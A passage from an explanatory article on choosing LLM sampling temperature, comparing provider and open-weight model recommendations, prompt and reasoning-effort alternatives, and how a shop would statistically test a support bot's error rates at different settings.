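This evidence is a reason to avoid very low temperatures when a model reasons at length, but it doesn't show that 1.0 is the best temperature for every reasoning model. Testoni and Calixto found that DeepSeek-R1-70B was less accurate at 1.0 than at 0.6, the value DeepSeek had recommended for R1. Looping in long calculations is also weak evidence about short replies to customers.

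A single temperature normally applies to everything the model writes, including reasoning the customer never sees, so a company that raises it for a livelier reply also makes the reasoning more random. A provider could in principle fix the temperature for the reasoning and let customers set it for the final reply. This would address Google's stated concern while leaving customers some control.

One user in the thread about Gemini 3.5 Flash objected that the model was no longer suitable for long conversations, because they need a lower temperature and top-p. The evidence on this is mixed. With long documents, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated somewhat more answers at T = 1 than at T = 0. But Roig also found that looping at T = 0 was worst with long documents.

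Other developers object that they have to retest working products at short notice, or that they relied on temperature zero for repeatable output. Temperature zero never guaranteed identical text, but losing it still makes output less repeatable. In Thinking Machines Lab's test at temperature zero, the replies began to differ only after about a hundred tokens. Sampling at T = 1 would normally produce differences much sooner.

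### What makers of open-weight models recommend

People who run open-weight models can still choose any setting, but the models' makers have also moved away from recommending a separate temperature for each task. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 comes with a temperature of 1, a top-k of 64 and a top-p of 0.95 in LM Studio, a program for running models locally. A practical advantage of a temperature of 1 is that programs get the same result whether they apply temperature before or after truncation.

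Alibaba's 2025 decoding recommendations for Qwen3 depended on whether the model was reasoning. With reasoning on, Alibaba suggested a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, and warned against greedy decoding because it could cause endless repetition. With reasoning off, it suggested a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. DeepSeek gave similar advice for R1, accepting any temperature from 0.5 to 0.7.

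The makers of Gemma 4, Qwen3 and R1 therefore recommend different temperatures, but none recommends greedy decoding for reasoning. A deployer who switches from R1 to Gemma 4 and keeps the old temperature of 0.6 may be using a worse setting for the new model. There are enough recommendations that practitioners collect them in guides such as *Agentic LLM Inference Parameters Reference for Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4*. This guide is for people whose models use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, where unstable sampling can waste time and tokens on repeated attempts.

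The model maker's recommended settings are a sensible starting point because the maker can test many settings on many tasks. But makers benefit from high benchmark scores, and benchmarks contain a lot of mathematics and code, so the recommended settings may be wrong for a product like a bereavement helpline or a children's story app.

### Documents, prompts and reasoning effort

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its chatbot has learned from other shops' websites that 14 days is more common. When a customer asks about returns, the model gives "14" a probability of 0.6 and "30" a probability of 0.4. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of the correct answer from 40% to 31%.

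Now suppose the deployer puts the shop's policy into the prompt, which raises the logit of "30" by 4 relative to "14". This multiplies the odds in favour of "30" by e⁴, or about 55, and raises its probability to 97%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would then raise it to 99.9%, but only because the document has already made the correct answer the most likely one. If the shop's search system supplies last year's policy by mistake, a low temperature makes the chatbot repeat the outdated answer more consistently.

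This agrees with Shuster and colleagues' results, in which a chatbot made less than a third as many errors once it could search Wikipedia. Improving the source of the facts usually helps more than adjusting the temperature.

Google recommends using a system instruction, a set of directions that applies to the whole conversation, instead of lowering the temperature. The instruction should give explicit rules for the deployer's use. Google's example for a request to translate a phrase into Spanish is a rule to output only the translation. Such a rule removes many differences between replies, but the model still draws its tokens at random, so the wording of the translation can change.

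Prompts can also reduce repetition. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may use the same phrases in separate conversations, and offers developers a prompt that lists words and constructions to avoid. The prompt removes particular phrases, but it may not make the replies more varied. In the earlier example of three equally good jokes, post-training gave them probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. If the deployer bans the first joke, the second one's probability rises to 0.77, so the chatbot tells it almost as often as it told the first.

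Asking for several answers in one prompt works better, as an earlier section showed. The deployer's software can also make the random choice itself, for example by picking one of fifty joke topics before each conversation and adding it to the prompt. Gu and colleagues found that models chose much more evenly when the prompt supplied a random number. Adding randomness through the prompt works even if the provider has fixed the temperature. Unlike changing the temperature, it also lets the deployer vary the jokes without varying the returns policy.

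Reasoning effort has replaced temperature as the main setting that providers expect customers to adjust by task. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced a setting that limits how deeply the model reasons. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google recommends minimal reasoning for sorting large numbers of items or extracting data from them, and more for multi-step tool use. Anthropic offers five levels for Claude Opus 5, from "low" for short, well-defined tasks to "max" for the most demanding ones, and advises developers to retest the levels whenever they change models.

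More effort gives a model more room to calculate or check its work, so it can help with errors that come from answering too early, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Anthropic warns that the highest effort level can lead to overthinking on simple tasks. Less effort doesn't reliably make replies shorter, and Anthropic recommends asking for a particular length in the prompt. Effort is therefore a poor substitute for a setting that makes conversation livelier or plainer.

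### When separate settings are worthwhile

Separate temperatures make the most sense when a deployer runs an open-weight model without reasoning and uses it for very different kinds of work. In Kong and Lin's experiment with such a model, greedy decoding did better at mathematics and a temperature of 0.7 did better in conversation, so a company that used one setting for both would get worse results on one of them. Systems that sample many answers and then vote on them or test them also need some randomness, whatever temperature the company uses elsewhere.

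The gain from tuning decoding by task depends on how often the software identifies the task correctly. Suppose a chatbot's policy answers contain errors 4% of the time at a low temperature and 6% at a high one. If the software sends 90% of policy questions to the low setting and misclassifies the rest as chat, the error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 6%, or 4.2%, close to the 4% that perfect classification would give. If it identifies only 5% of them, as Kong and Lin's network did with mathematics problems, the error rate is 5.9%, barely below the 6% from using the high temperature for every question.

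Many messages also contain both kinds of request. A customer might write that the shoes were for a wedding that was cancelled, and ask whether the shop will take them back. The reply should be sympathetic and state the policy accurately. A cautious rule would be to use the low setting for any message that might need a fact, and the high one only for messages that clearly don't. Methods that predict a temperature from the conversation are meant to automate this choice, but they also make errors and need separate testing.

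One default is easier to maintain. The deployer has fewer combinations to test and no classifier that can fail, and can adopt the maker's new recommendation when the model changes. If tuning by task changes the error rate by only a fraction of a percentage point, this convenience may well matter more. With OpenAI's models, separate temperatures would also require separate models, because the deployer has to turn reasoning off to set the temperature. The deployer could use GPT-6.1 Terra for small talk and GPT-6 Astra for policy questions, but any improvement in the small talk might come from the change of model, since OpenAI recommends Terra for "clear, natural writing".

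### Testing a support bot

Suppose an online shop runs its support bot on an open-weight model and is deciding whether to raise the temperature from 0.3 to 1. The bot answers 10,000 policy questions a month and also chats with customers. A higher temperature might make the chat less repetitive, but if it also raised the policy error rate from 4% to 6%, the bot would give 200 more wrong answers a month.

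The shop should test the two kinds of conversation separately. For policy questions, checkers should compare each reply with the written policy, because a friendly reply with the wrong deadline can easily look right. They should mark each reply as correct, wrong or declined, and count the declined ones separately because a bot can avoid errors by answering less often.

The number of replies depends on how small a difference the shop wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, each setting needs about

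n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent replies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the settings are equally accurate, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For error rates of 4% and 6%, n is about 1,860. The shop therefore needs 3,720 replies in total, and at two minutes each, checking them would take 124 hours.

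A quick trial is likely to miss a real increase in errors. With 300 replies per setting, the shop would miss a rise from 4% to 6% about four times in five. In *MemoReason*, moving from T = 0 to T = 1 raised Qwen3.5-27B's error rate on real facts from 8.3% to 9.0%, and detecting a difference that small would take about 25,300 replies per setting. Few deployers could check that many, so a typical test can rule out a large increase in errors but not a small one.

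The replies also have to be independent. Asking 186 questions ten times each gives 1,860 replies, but the bot will tend to get the same questions wrong each time. If errors in replies to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, and each setting is tested on different questions, the 1,860 replies give about as much information as 338 independent ones.

Asking the same questions at both settings reduces the amount of checking needed. Suppose 3% of questions get a wrong answer at both temperatures, 1% only at the lower one and 3% only at the higher one. The error rates are still 4% and 6%, but the shop needs only about 780 questions, each asked once per setting, and the checking time falls from 124 hours to 52. The shop won't know in advance how much the errors overlap, so it could estimate this from a small pilot and then draw new questions for the main test.

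An AI judge could reduce the checking time further, but its mistakes make the difference harder to detect. If it catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones, the error rates will appear to be 6.5% and 8.2%. If the shop uses different questions for each setting, it would then need about 3,500 replies per setting, nearly twice as many as before. Google Cloud advises developers to check that a judge's verdicts match people's, and to have several people test the judge's instructions independently, because differing interpretations show that the instructions are unclear.

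For the chat, the shop could show people two replies to the same message, one from each temperature, in random order, and ask which they prefer. If 60% of people would prefer the higher-temperature reply, about 194 comparisons would give the same 80% chance of detecting it. Each person sees only one reply from each setting, so this test doesn't measure repetition. For that, the shop could generate ten replies at each setting to each of a hundred typical messages and count how many differ in substance. It should also check how many customers return for another chat, since only they could notice a difference in repetition.

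The shop should decide in advance how large a rise in errors it would accept, then check whether the confidence interval stays below that limit. Failing to find a significant rise doesn't prove that the higher temperature is safe. Suppose the shop tests 1,860 separate questions at each setting and finds error rates of 4.2% and 4.6%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. The shop can accept the higher temperature if its limit is two points, but it needs more data if its limit is one.

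If policy errors clearly rise and people clearly prefer the new chat, the shop can use separate settings for policy questions and chat, and test how often its software recognises a policy question. If errors rise and the chat is no better, it should keep the lower temperature for everything. If it tries several temperatures and picks the one with the best score, it should test that temperature again on new questions, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

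Google Cloud also suggests tests with live customers, such as giving some of them the new version, adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or recording how often people change the model's output. These methods can show whether customers like the chat, but they are weak tests of whether its policy answers are correct. A customer wrongly told that they can return an item may press thumbs-up and discover the mistake only when the shop refuses the return. The shop could look for such cases by comparing the bot's answers with later complaints.

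A shop that uses a hosted model with fixed sampling can compare two prompts, two levels of reasoning effort or two ways of finding the right policy document with the same test. It should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. This can happen without any action by the shop, as it did for applications still requesting Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026.
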